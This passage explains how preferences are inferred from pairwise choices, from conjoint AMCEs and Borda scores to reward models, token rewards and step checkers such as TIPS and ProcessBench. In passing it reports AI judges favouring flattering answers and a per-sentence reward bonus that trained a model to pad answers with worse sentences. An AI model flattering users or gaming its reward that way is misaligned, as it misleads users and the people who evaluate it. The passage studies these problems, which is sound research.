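| | Part-worth | AMCE, half correct | AMCE, 90% correct |
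|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 | 36.5 points | 36.5 points |
| Source | 0.8 | 13.7 points | 16.9 points |
| Shortness | 0.4 | 6.8 points | 8.3 points |

A source matters more in the last column because the two answers there rarely differ in correctness, so smaller advantages decide more of the choices. The utilities contain no interaction, but the logistic curve produces an interaction in the choice shares.

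Comparing AMCEs between groups can also mislead, because each AMCE is measured against a baseline level. Suppose answers can end with a citation, advice or a joke. One group of readers chooses these answers 55, 50 and 45 per cent of the time, and another chooses them 55, 60 and 35 per cent of the time. With the joke as the baseline, the citation's AMCE is 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, although both groups choose answers with citations equally often. Comparing the shares themselves, called marginal means, avoids this problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, reports mainly marginal means.

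### The dispute over what the average means

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. Researchers often mistakenly read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people prefer the attribute.

This can happen without noise. Suppose Ana and Ben rank the eight antibiotic answers by correctness, then by source, and prefer the shorter answer only to break a tie. Chloe ranks every long answer above every short one. Against a rival drawn at random from the eight, making an answer short raises the chance that Ana picks it by 12.5 percentage points, does the same for Ben, and lowers the chance that Chloe picks it by 50. The AMCE of shortness is therefore −8.3 points. But if every pair in the survey differed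 only in length, the short answer would win two thirds of the choices.

Chloe has more influence on the AMCE because length determines her choice whenever the two answers differ in length, which happens half the time. Length determines Ana's and Ben's choices only when the answers differ in length alone, which happens one time in eight. Abramson and colleagues proved that when all levels are equally likely and independent, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. The score combines the direction of a preference with its intensity, measured by how many rivals an attribute helps a profile beat.

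Kirk Bansak and co-authors, who include the three inventors of the AMCE, reply that an election mixes the two in the same way. If the candidates and voters match those in the survey, the AMCE equals the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, whatever form people's preferences take. In their example, most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal. But candidates almost always differ in other ways, so handedness would decide hardly any votes and its AMCE would be close to zero. Counting the voters who prefer right-handed candidates would make handedness look like one of the most important attributes.

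They accept that a positive AMCE doesn't show that a majority prefers the attribute, and that raising vote share by 5 points doesn't necessarily raise the chance of winning by 5 points. They also argue that a typical conjoint survey can't reliably estimate the share of people who prefer an attribute, because each person makes too few choices.

There is also a more general argument for counting intensity of preference. Maskin (2022) proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that meets a set of conditions that includes the standard axioms for majority rule and a weakened form of Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on a third. Arrow's original requirement prevents a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel.

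Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they want to answer different questions. The AMCE is a good choice for forecasting vote shares but a poor one for describing what most people want, though many readers of studies on immigration or housing interpret it that way.

A developer of a language model has a third question, which is how to serve users who each see one answer at a time. If Chloe loses six times as much from a short answer as Ana gains, long answers may be the better default. But choices can't establish this because scale and noise are confounded, so Chloe's −3 might mean only that she chooses more consistently. The developer could avoid the comparison by giving Chloe long answers and the others short ones.

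### Hidden disagreement in a reward model

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward models have the same property. They studied preference data with a hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. Let w(a) be the average share of choices that response a wins against all N responses in the data, counting a comparison with itself as a half. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores r then satisfy, for every a,

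(1/N) · Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = w(a)

The left side rises with r(a), so a response that wins a larger share always gets a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Real reward models have to give similar responses similar scores, so the result holds only approximately for them.

A poor response can therefore change which of two better ones gets the higher reward. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a brief answer, then a full one, then a rambling one. The other 40 per cent prefer the full answer, then the rambling one, then the brief one.

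| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% against full, 60% against rambling | 60% |
| Full | 40% against brief, 100% against rambling | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% against brief, 0% against full | 20% |

The full answer gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of raters like the brief one best. Without the rambling answer in the data, the brief one would get the highest reward. A dataset with many bad long answers therefore raises the reward of good long ones, and with a dense reward, every sentence that makes them long would get a higher reward too.

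Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement. They found that using these ranges made a chatbot less vulnerable to prompts that trick it into giving harmful answers. In those cases, raters who judged helpfulness and those who judged harmlessness had pulled the scores in opposite directions.

In 2025, Ali Shirali and colleagues showed that a single language model serves a mixed population best by maximising the average reward across types of user, but that learning this average requires information about the raters as well as their choices. In the same year, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much users can lose under standard training. They compared the average utility it achieves with the best achievable under the same penalty for moving away from the original model. In the worst case, the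 ratio of the best utility to the achieved utility grows exponentially with how reliably raters pick the option they prefer, and for some ways of choosing which pairs of responses to compare, it has no limit. These worst-case results don't show how much today's users lose.

### Estimating each person's weights

Conjoint researchers have long estimated how weights vary between people. The standard tool is the mixed logit model, which assumes that each person's list of weights β comes from a distribution f, often a normal one, with mean μ and covariance Ω. The probability of all of one person's choices is

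P_i = ∫ [ Π_t P(choice t | β) ] · f(β | μ, Ω) dβ

The product inside the integral uses the same β for every choice because one person made all the choices.

This requires data that show which choices came from the same rater. Suppose the three raters each judge two pairs like the first one. If they all had the same 43 per cent chance of picking the short answer, a rater would pick it twice 19 per cent of the time. With their actual weights, this happens 26 per cent of the time, because Ana and Ben often pick it twice. Analysts can't see this difference in a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice. PRISM records this, so they can estimate individual weights from its data.

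Hierarchical Bayes then estimates a β for each person by combining that person's choices with what the rest of the sample shows about f. Suppose weights on brevity have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population, and each rater judges nine pairs that differ only in length. If Ana's true weight is 0.5 and she picks the short answer six times, her most probable weight is 0.47. If Chloe's true weight is −3 and she picks the long answer all nine times, her most probable weight is −1.6, about half the true value. Nine identical choices show the direction of her preference but little about its size, so the estimate relies more on the population, in which a weight of −3 is rare. The method can therefore understate the needs of the users whom a pooled reward serves worst.

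Estimating one person's weights from their choices alone takes many choices. Even when the answers differ only in length, Ana has to make about 65 choices to put her estimated weight on length 1.96 standard errors above zero. About ten choices are enough to show that Chloe prefers long answers. Respondents made five or six choices each in the surveys by Hainmueller and colleagues, and nine in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where all the attributes could influence each choice.

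Counting each person's choices doesn't solve the problem. In a large population with the same mix of weights as our three raters, two thirds of people prefer short answers. But after nine choices each, 22 per cent of the people who prefer short answers would have picked the long answer more often by chance. We would then estimate from the count that only 52 per cent of the population prefer short answers.

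Researchers can also split the sample into groups, for instance by age or political views. *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments* argues that group averages miss the variation within each group, and proposes estimating a marginal component effect for every respondent. Because each respondent makes so few choices, these estimates are more useful for showing how widely preferences vary than for determining what one person wants.

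### When noise looks like a difference in taste

Doubling a rater's noise halves all of that rater's coefficients, as in the earlier comparison of three groups of readers. Suppose all raters have the same part-worths, but half of them are twice as noisy as the rest. A mixed logit model that assumes equal noise would treat this difference in noise as a difference in how much raters value every attribute. If the coefficient for correctness is 2.0 for the less noisy half and 1.0 for the noisier half, its estimated standard deviation would be 0.5.

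Noise alone can't change the ratios between a rater's coefficients or reverse their signs, so it can't explain why Ana likes short answers and Chloe doesn't.

Differences in noise also affect whose values the pooled estimate reflects. If one rater has a weight of 1 on brevity and another has −1, their preferences cancel when both are equally noisy. But if the rater who prefers long answers is twice as noisy, the two raters choose the short answer 73 and 38 per cent of the time, and the pooled rate is 55 per cent, which favours the less noisy rater. That seems reasonable when noise comes from carelessness, but raters can also be noisy because they are reading in a second language or judging an unfamiliar subject. The pooled reward then underweights a group of users for reasons unrelated to what they want.

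### Can AI labellers stand in for people?

If a language model could imitate individual people, it could make thousands of choices for each of them, removing the shortage of choices per person. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested such imitation in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published conjoint studies with 13 experimental setups in total. They gave each human respondent's demographic details and pairs of profiles to five language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

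The imitation became worse as the tests became more demanding:

| What the models had to reproduce | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each level of each attribute | Close in all 13 setups with all five models |
| Whether each AMCE was positive or negative | Right for about 70 per cent of levels or more in most cases |
| The size of each AMCE | Often wrong by 5 percentage points or more on average |
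| The choices of individual people | Below the required standard in every test |

An error of 5 points is large, because the median AMCE in 15 highly cited experiments was also about 5 points. Estimates for subgroups were less reliable than those for the whole sample. Changing the language model often changed the estimates by more than sampling error, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion by using a different model.

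The standard for individual choices was a score of 0.7 out of 1 on a measure of agreement, which is demanding because people in studies of this kind repeat their own choices only about three quarters of the time. If the models' training data included the published studies, the models could have reproduced the findings instead of simulating the respondents, which would make the results look better than they should. But Hung and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason at length before answering, and the models they used are well behind the best ones available now. Newer models may do better, especially on the size of effects.

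Hung and colleagues suggest that language models tend to replace a range of opinions with the most common one. If that happened with our three raters, the AI labeller would choose the short answer almost every time. The estimate would match the majority's preference, but the labels would not reflect Chloe's preference or show that anyone disagreed.

If a developer instead asks a language model which answer is better, without having it imitate anyone, all the labels come from a single source. The choices can then reveal a consistent set of weights, and more labels make the estimates more precise. But these are the language model's weights. For the AI judges that picked flattering answers in at least three quarters of pairs, when people did so only half the time, the estimated value of flattery would have been positive and precise.

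The developer could measure and correct that kind of average error by collecting human labels on a random sample of the same pairs. To recover the differences between people as well, the developer would need many choices from each person, which is the expense that AI labels were meant to avoid.

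## Do the inferred values match what people or checkers say about the parts?

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts choices they held out of its training data. For a dense reward, this tests only the totals. Sentence rewards of (1, 0, 1) and (5, −4, 1) both add up to 2, so new choices between whole responses can't distinguish them, however many there are. Finding out which is right requires comparing the rewards with evidence about the sentences themselves.

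Papers on token rewards often offer only examples as evidence that the rewards match what people or checkers say about the parts. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) have a language model correct the losing response with as few changes as possible, then give the changed tokens extra weight in training. They show the token rewards for one pair of responses, about putting five numbers in descending order. They measure the accuracy of the rewards on whole responses rather than individual tokens, and report 73.60 per cent, against 72.19 per cent for the ordinary method.

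Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get rough token labels from the language model itself. They tell it to rewrite an answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse, and compare the probabilities it gives each token of the original:

label = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5

A token with a probability of 60 per cent under the first instruction and 20 per cent under the second gets a label of 0.25. Training then fits people's choices between whole responses while pulling the implied token rewards towards these labels. The paper presents three tokens as evidence that the rewards are sensible. One comes from an answer with "Test" written entirely in capitals, when the user had asked for only the first letter to be capitalised. The new method gave this token a negative reward, while Direct Preference Optimization gave it a positive one. Zhou and colleagues list the lack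 of quantitative results on token rewards as a limitation, and wrote that they knew of no benchmark for such rewards at the time.

### Turning every intermediate score into a forecast

An ordinary reward model outputs a number after every token, but its training uses only the last one. In Qwen3 32B, a reward model trained this way and shown the first half of each response picked the preferred one 60.1 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the intermediate numbers too, and calls the method temporally coherent reward modelling. Let r_k be the output after token k, and r_K the output after the last token. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on r_K and adds two more for each response:

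lookahead loss = Σ_k (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness loss = Σ_k (r_{k−1} − r_k)²

In both, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The total loss weights the lookahead loss by 0.01 and the smoothness loss by 0.1.

Squaring the errors makes each intermediate score an average of the possible final scores. Suppose half the training answers that open with a certain sentence end with a score of 3 and the other half with a score of 1. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 2, the expected final score. The smoothness loss has the same ideal solution, because averaging the expected scores at the next step also gives the expected final score. In practice, lookahead targets are noisier, while smoothness targets pass on any mistakes in the next prediction. Reinforcement learning has long used both kinds of target to train value functions, which predict future reward.

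The change in score from one token to the next, r_k − r_{k−1}, then serves as a token reward, and the changes add up to the final score. In the terms of potential shaping, whole choices leave the intermediate scores free, and the two added losses select one set of them. That set depends on how the text usually continues. Take a correct, long answer that is worth 2.8 with a source and 2.0 without one, and suppose its writer has reached the place where a citation could go:

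| | Writer who cites 90% of the time | Writer who cites 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final score before the citation | 2.72 | 2.08 |
| Change if the citation appears | +0.08 | +0.72 |
| Change if it doesn't | −0.72 | −0.08 |

The difference between citing and not citing is 0.8 in both columns, which is the part-worth of a source, so these changes in score can rank alternatives at one place in a response. They also suit training methods that credit each token with later rewards as well as immediate ones. But they are misleading as measures of a sentence's own value, because the same citation raises the score nine times as much in the second column, where it was unexpected. Nikulkov similarly notes that the intermediate score measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the quality of the text so far.

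For Qwen3 32B, the added losses raised half-response accuracy from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, while accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same (93.5 and 93.6). Half-response accuracy also rose from 51.1 to 84.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3 to 57.6 for Qwen3 1.7B. On Qwen3 1.7B, the implicit rewards of Direct Preference Optimization reached 75.3 per cent on half-responses but were less accurate on complete responses.

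This is a real improvement in forecasting, but the model is still predicting choices between complete responses, and nobody judged the halves. For example, an opening might show that a weaker language model wrote the response, and the reward model could then predict a loss even if nothing in the opening itself was wrong. The scores also aren't exact expectations. If they were, the final score would equal the current one on average, but high scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. The scores therefore move too little early on, and later tokens receive some of the credit or blame for earlier ones.

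One of the paper's examples is a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. It would be hard to show more clearly where the answer went wrong, but the error is obvious, as in the examples from earlier methods.

### A test with labelled steps

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a checker can determine whether a step is valid. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or mark all the steps as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones, so a model that marks almost everything as correct scores badly. A model with 90 per cent accuracy on correct solutions and 30 per cent on faulty ones has an F1 of 45.

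Nikulkov reports these averages over four sets of problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions:

| Source of the step scores | Parameters | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based credit | 8 billion | Final answers | 24.7 |
| Implicit rewards | 8 billion | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Temporally coherent model | 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Temporally coherent model | 8 billion | Choices between responses | 23.7 |
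| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | Steps | 78.3 |

Size explains little of the best-scoring model's lead. It is nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter models, but its 7-billion-parameter version scores almost as well. Step labels and a base model built for mathematics seem to matter much more. Attention-based credit may do badly because it gives every token in a response a reward of the same sign, so an error gets the same sign as the correct steps around it.

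The lead of 1.7 points over implicit rewards is small, and nearly all of it comes from one set of olympiad problems. On school arithmetic, the implicit rewards scored higher, 72.1 against 68.9. The fourth row matters more for anyone working with people's preferences. The same method trained on ordinary preference pairs scored 23.7, about half as much. Those pairs weren't mainly about mathematics, so the change of subject explains part of the drop. Even so, the model located few of the wrong steps, although it picks the preferred half-response 84.7 per cent of the time.

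Some of the gap between forecasts and step labels would remain with unlimited data, because forecasts predict the final score while labels record whether each step is correct. A mistake that the writer usually notices and corrects barely lowers the expected final score, even though the step is wrong. The expected score drops a good deal when the writer starts a proof they can't finish, but a checker would still mark the first step correct if it is valid.

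### Better step labels from final answers

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) describes TIPS, a method for training a language model to check solutions to mathematics problems. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step as valid or not, and then says whether the final answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that last verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. No one grades the step labels. TIPS is based on the idea that careful checking of steps leads to correct verdicts more often, so rewarding the verdicts also strengthens the checking.

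After training on 3,200 solutions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, up from 60.3. It scored higher than the 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels, and higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which the researchers only prompted. It scored lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). Implicit rewards from a closely related model reached only 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions.

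Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the reasoning, Y is the true step labels, D is whether the final answer is correct, and R is what the model's internal state contains before it starts to reason. The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are also known. If a correct and an incorrect answer are equally likely at the start, the model's verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

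The bound explains only part of how the model locates errors. An outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right-hand side of the bound can never exceed one bit, but it takes three bits to identify which of eight equally likely steps contains the first error. Most of the information about where the error is must come from what the model already knew about checking mathematics. An experiment supports this. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter instruction model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them without reasoning first.

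Another experiment shows why accurate outcome predictions can't validate step values. During training, one 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at judging final answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise bad solutions without finding where they went wrong.

The method should transfer less well to preferences. In mathematics, the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term in the bound is small. But readers can reject an answer for being cold, long or irrelevant even when every sentence in it is true. The method already works somewhat less well for agents, which use tools over many turns. The same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent at finding the first mistake. The researchers explain that agents often fail because of something they didn't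 do, so there may be no wrong step to find.

### Asking people what each attribute is worth

Readers can say what they care about, and conjoint researchers have long compared such statements with choices. In the self-explicated method, a person rates the levels of each attribute, for example from 0 for a wrong answer to 10 for a correct one, and then divides 100 points among the attributes by importance. Multiplying the two gives the part-worths. A reader with the part-worths used throughout for the antibiotic answers (2.0 for correctness, 0.8 for a source and 0.4 for shortness) should give these attributes 62.5, 25 and 12.5 points. If this reader rates an answer with one slip at 4 out of 10, improving a wrong answer until only one slip remains is worth 0.4 × 62.5 = 25 points, as much as adding a source.

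The points make sense only if the person knows which change each attribute refers to, such as from long to short. To relate the points to choice probabilities, a researcher also has to use some choices to estimate how much utility a point is worth. A person asked about both "readable" and "easy to understand" may give full points to each, which counts the same benefit twice.

Despite these problems, the direct method predicts choices surprisingly well. Researchers once tried to improve on it by combining people's self-explicated weights with the results of a conjoint study of each person's most important attributes. The self-explicated weights alone predicted slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Srinivasan and Netzer (2007), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, improved the questions instead. Their method has people compare the importance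 of two attributes at a time and picks each pair to reveal as much as possible. In a study of digital cameras with twelve attributes, it correctly predicted 35 to 52 per cent more top choices than two conjoint methods and the traditional direct method. These gains are relative, so if another method predicted 40 per cent of top choices, this one would predict 54 to 61 per cent.

The cameras came with a fixed list of attributes. An AI response doesn't, and there the match between statements and choices is much weaker.

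### What people said and rewarded in PRISM

PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, is well suited to this comparison because participants both rated how important various attributes of a response were to them and scored actual responses. They gave the importance ratings before talking to any model, then scored up to four models' answers to each of their opening prompts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. They computed measures of seven attributes from the survey, such as factuality and safety, using the text of each response. They also added five features that the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, formatting and refusals.

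The unlisted features mattered at least as much as the listed ones. Text measures of the listed attributes raised the explained share of the variation in scores from 19.5 to 22.6 per cent, and the unlisted features alone raised it to 23.1. Length had the largest weight. A response that was one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, and one with more refusal language scored 2.1 points lower. The median response had only 57 words, so extra length probably often meant extra content, and readers of much longer answers might not reward extra length.

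Whether people's priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured the attributes:

| Measure of an attribute | Average link between stated importance and weight in scores |
|---|---|
| Computed from the text of the response | 0.08 |
| Other participants' opinion of the model that wrote it | 0.93 |

Zero means no link, and only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. People who said that factuality mattered gave higher scores to models that other people found factual, but not to responses with more numbers and capitalised words, which was the text measure of factuality. The text measure was probably poor. Averaging other people's opinions also removes a lot of noise, which would strengthen the link by itself. When the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different attribute, the link disappeared (−0.06), so it doesn't just reflect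 people giving higher scores to generally good models.

A mismatch between inferred part-worths and survey answers may mean that people don't know what they value, that the inference is wrong, or that the computer measured something different under the same name.

Participants' specific requests predicted the weight they gave to length better than their general priorities did. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in other conversations, even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The stated importance of one surveyed attribute relative to another did not predict the weight on length. The reasons people gave for a choice closely matched how they perceived the chosen response, but hardly matched its measured features. A developer who reads "I chose it because it was informative" therefore learns that the person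 found the response informative, but not which sentences gave that impression.

Knowing more about each person hardly helped to predict choices. A pooled linear model ranked 65.8 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and no kind of personal information raised accuracy by more than 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible pooled model raised it by 1.11 percentage points.

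Although these gains are small, people varied a lot in how much weight they put on length. Measured against the spread of each person's own scores, the weight averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter responses. But estimates from two halves of each person's data had a correlation of only 0.02, so the median of six conversations per person is too few to show who has which preference.

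### Asking people to mark passages

Labels on passages and steps are the most direct evidence about the parts of a response. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people mark irrelevant and incorrect passages in responses, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people judge each step of mathematical solutions. Both projects showed that such labels could work better than a single score for the whole response, but they depended on slow human work. Nikulkov argues that human labeling can't supply as much data as training now uses.

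Later projects therefore replaced most of the human labels, with mixed results. In one method, a language model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step is labelled good if some completions reach the right answer. Fan and colleagues point out that a wrong step can pass this test when the model recovers from it. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on such labels scored 28.9 and 26.6 on ProcessBench, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The Qwen models in the table above scored higher still with labels that combined repeated completions with a stronger model's judgement.

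For ordinary prose, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and then list the good and bad passages that the critique supported. Every token in a good passage gets +1, every token in a bad one −1 and the rest 0. The paper reports 82 to 94 per cent agreement with human annotators, depending on the task. A smaller model then learned to produce the labels itself, and it had trouble with the bad passages:

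| Task | Share of bad tokens that it found | Share of tokens it marked bad that were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71% | 84% |
| Summaries | 43% | 58% |
| General questions | 22% | 46% |

The table shows how well the small model matched GPT-4o's labels, which are the standard here. The model did best on code, where faults are often matters of fact, and worst on general questions, which are closest to the usual data on people's preferences.

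Labelling fewer tokens in summaries worked better when the labels were chosen carefully. Labelling about 70 per cent of the tokens, many of them words like "the" and "of", gave a score of 0.196 for overlap with human-written summaries. Labelling about 30 per cent, in passages that the critique had singled out, gave 0.291. A single score for the whole summary, with no part labels, gave 0.262. On code, asking GPT-4o for labels without a critique lowered the average share of problems solved from 66.1 to 59.2 per cent, which is below the 62.5 per cent from whole-response rewards.

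Labels of +1 and −1 also don't measure how good or bad a part is. A clumsy phrase and a toxic dose both get −1 per token, so a long clumsy sentence gets a larger total penalty than a short dangerous one.

### When a few part labels help

Choices between whole responses show how much better one response is than another, and part labels show which parts account for the difference. Combining them should help most when a label supplies information that the choices leave out. In the earlier example where every sourced answer was long, the choices showed only that a source was worth 0.4 more than shortness, and a penalty on large weights gave estimates that were each off by 0.6. If a reader instead said that a source was worth 0.9, shortness would have to be worth 0.5, and both estimates would be off by only 0.1. The reader's answer would improve on the penalty as long as it was off by less than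 0.6.

A direct answer adds little when the choices already determine a value well. With 300 well-designed choices, the standard error of a source's estimated value was about 0.2. If direct answers are typically off by 0.5, the best weighted average of the two estimates gives the direct answer only 14 per cent of the weight.

For segments, the gap is much larger. A few labels can fill it only if the reward depends on features that recur across sentences, because if every sentence in every context had its own reward, each label would determine only one value. If the reward does depend on such features, a few hundred judgements of whether an answer is better with or without its closing sentence could show whether citations, advice and jokes help at all, which choices among the three could not. These judgements could also reveal a constant bonus per sentence, the error that trained a language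 model to add worse and worse sentences.

The labels must also answer the right question. A label that says a sentence is true doesn't say how much readers care. One solution is to treat the labels as attributes and let the choices set their weights:

U = g × good passages − b × bad passages

Choices between responses with different numbers of each then determine g and b, provided that the two numbers don't always rise and fall together. Dangerous passages would need to be counted separately from clumsy ones. The method works only if the labels are reasonably complete. If a labeller finds only 22 per cent of the bad tokens, a response with many errors can appear to have very few.

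Some evidence suggests that mixing the two kinds of label works. EurusPRM, a model that scores mathematical steps, scored 34.5 on ProcessBench after training on final answers and 46.6 after a further stage with labels from a stronger model. With the rough token labels in *T-REG*, an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 47.0 to 50.8 per cent. The *T-REG* result shows that training improved, but not that the token values were more accurate.

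A developer who can get only a few part labels may do best to keep some of them out of training and use them as a test. If people judge 200 randomly chosen sentences as helpful or harmful, and the sign of the inferred reward agrees with them for 70 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 64 to 76 per cent. That is narrow enough to tell a useful division of the reward from a random one. Two people should judge each sentence independently, because 70 per cent is a poor result if they agree with each other 95 per cent of the time but a good one if they agree only 72 per cent.
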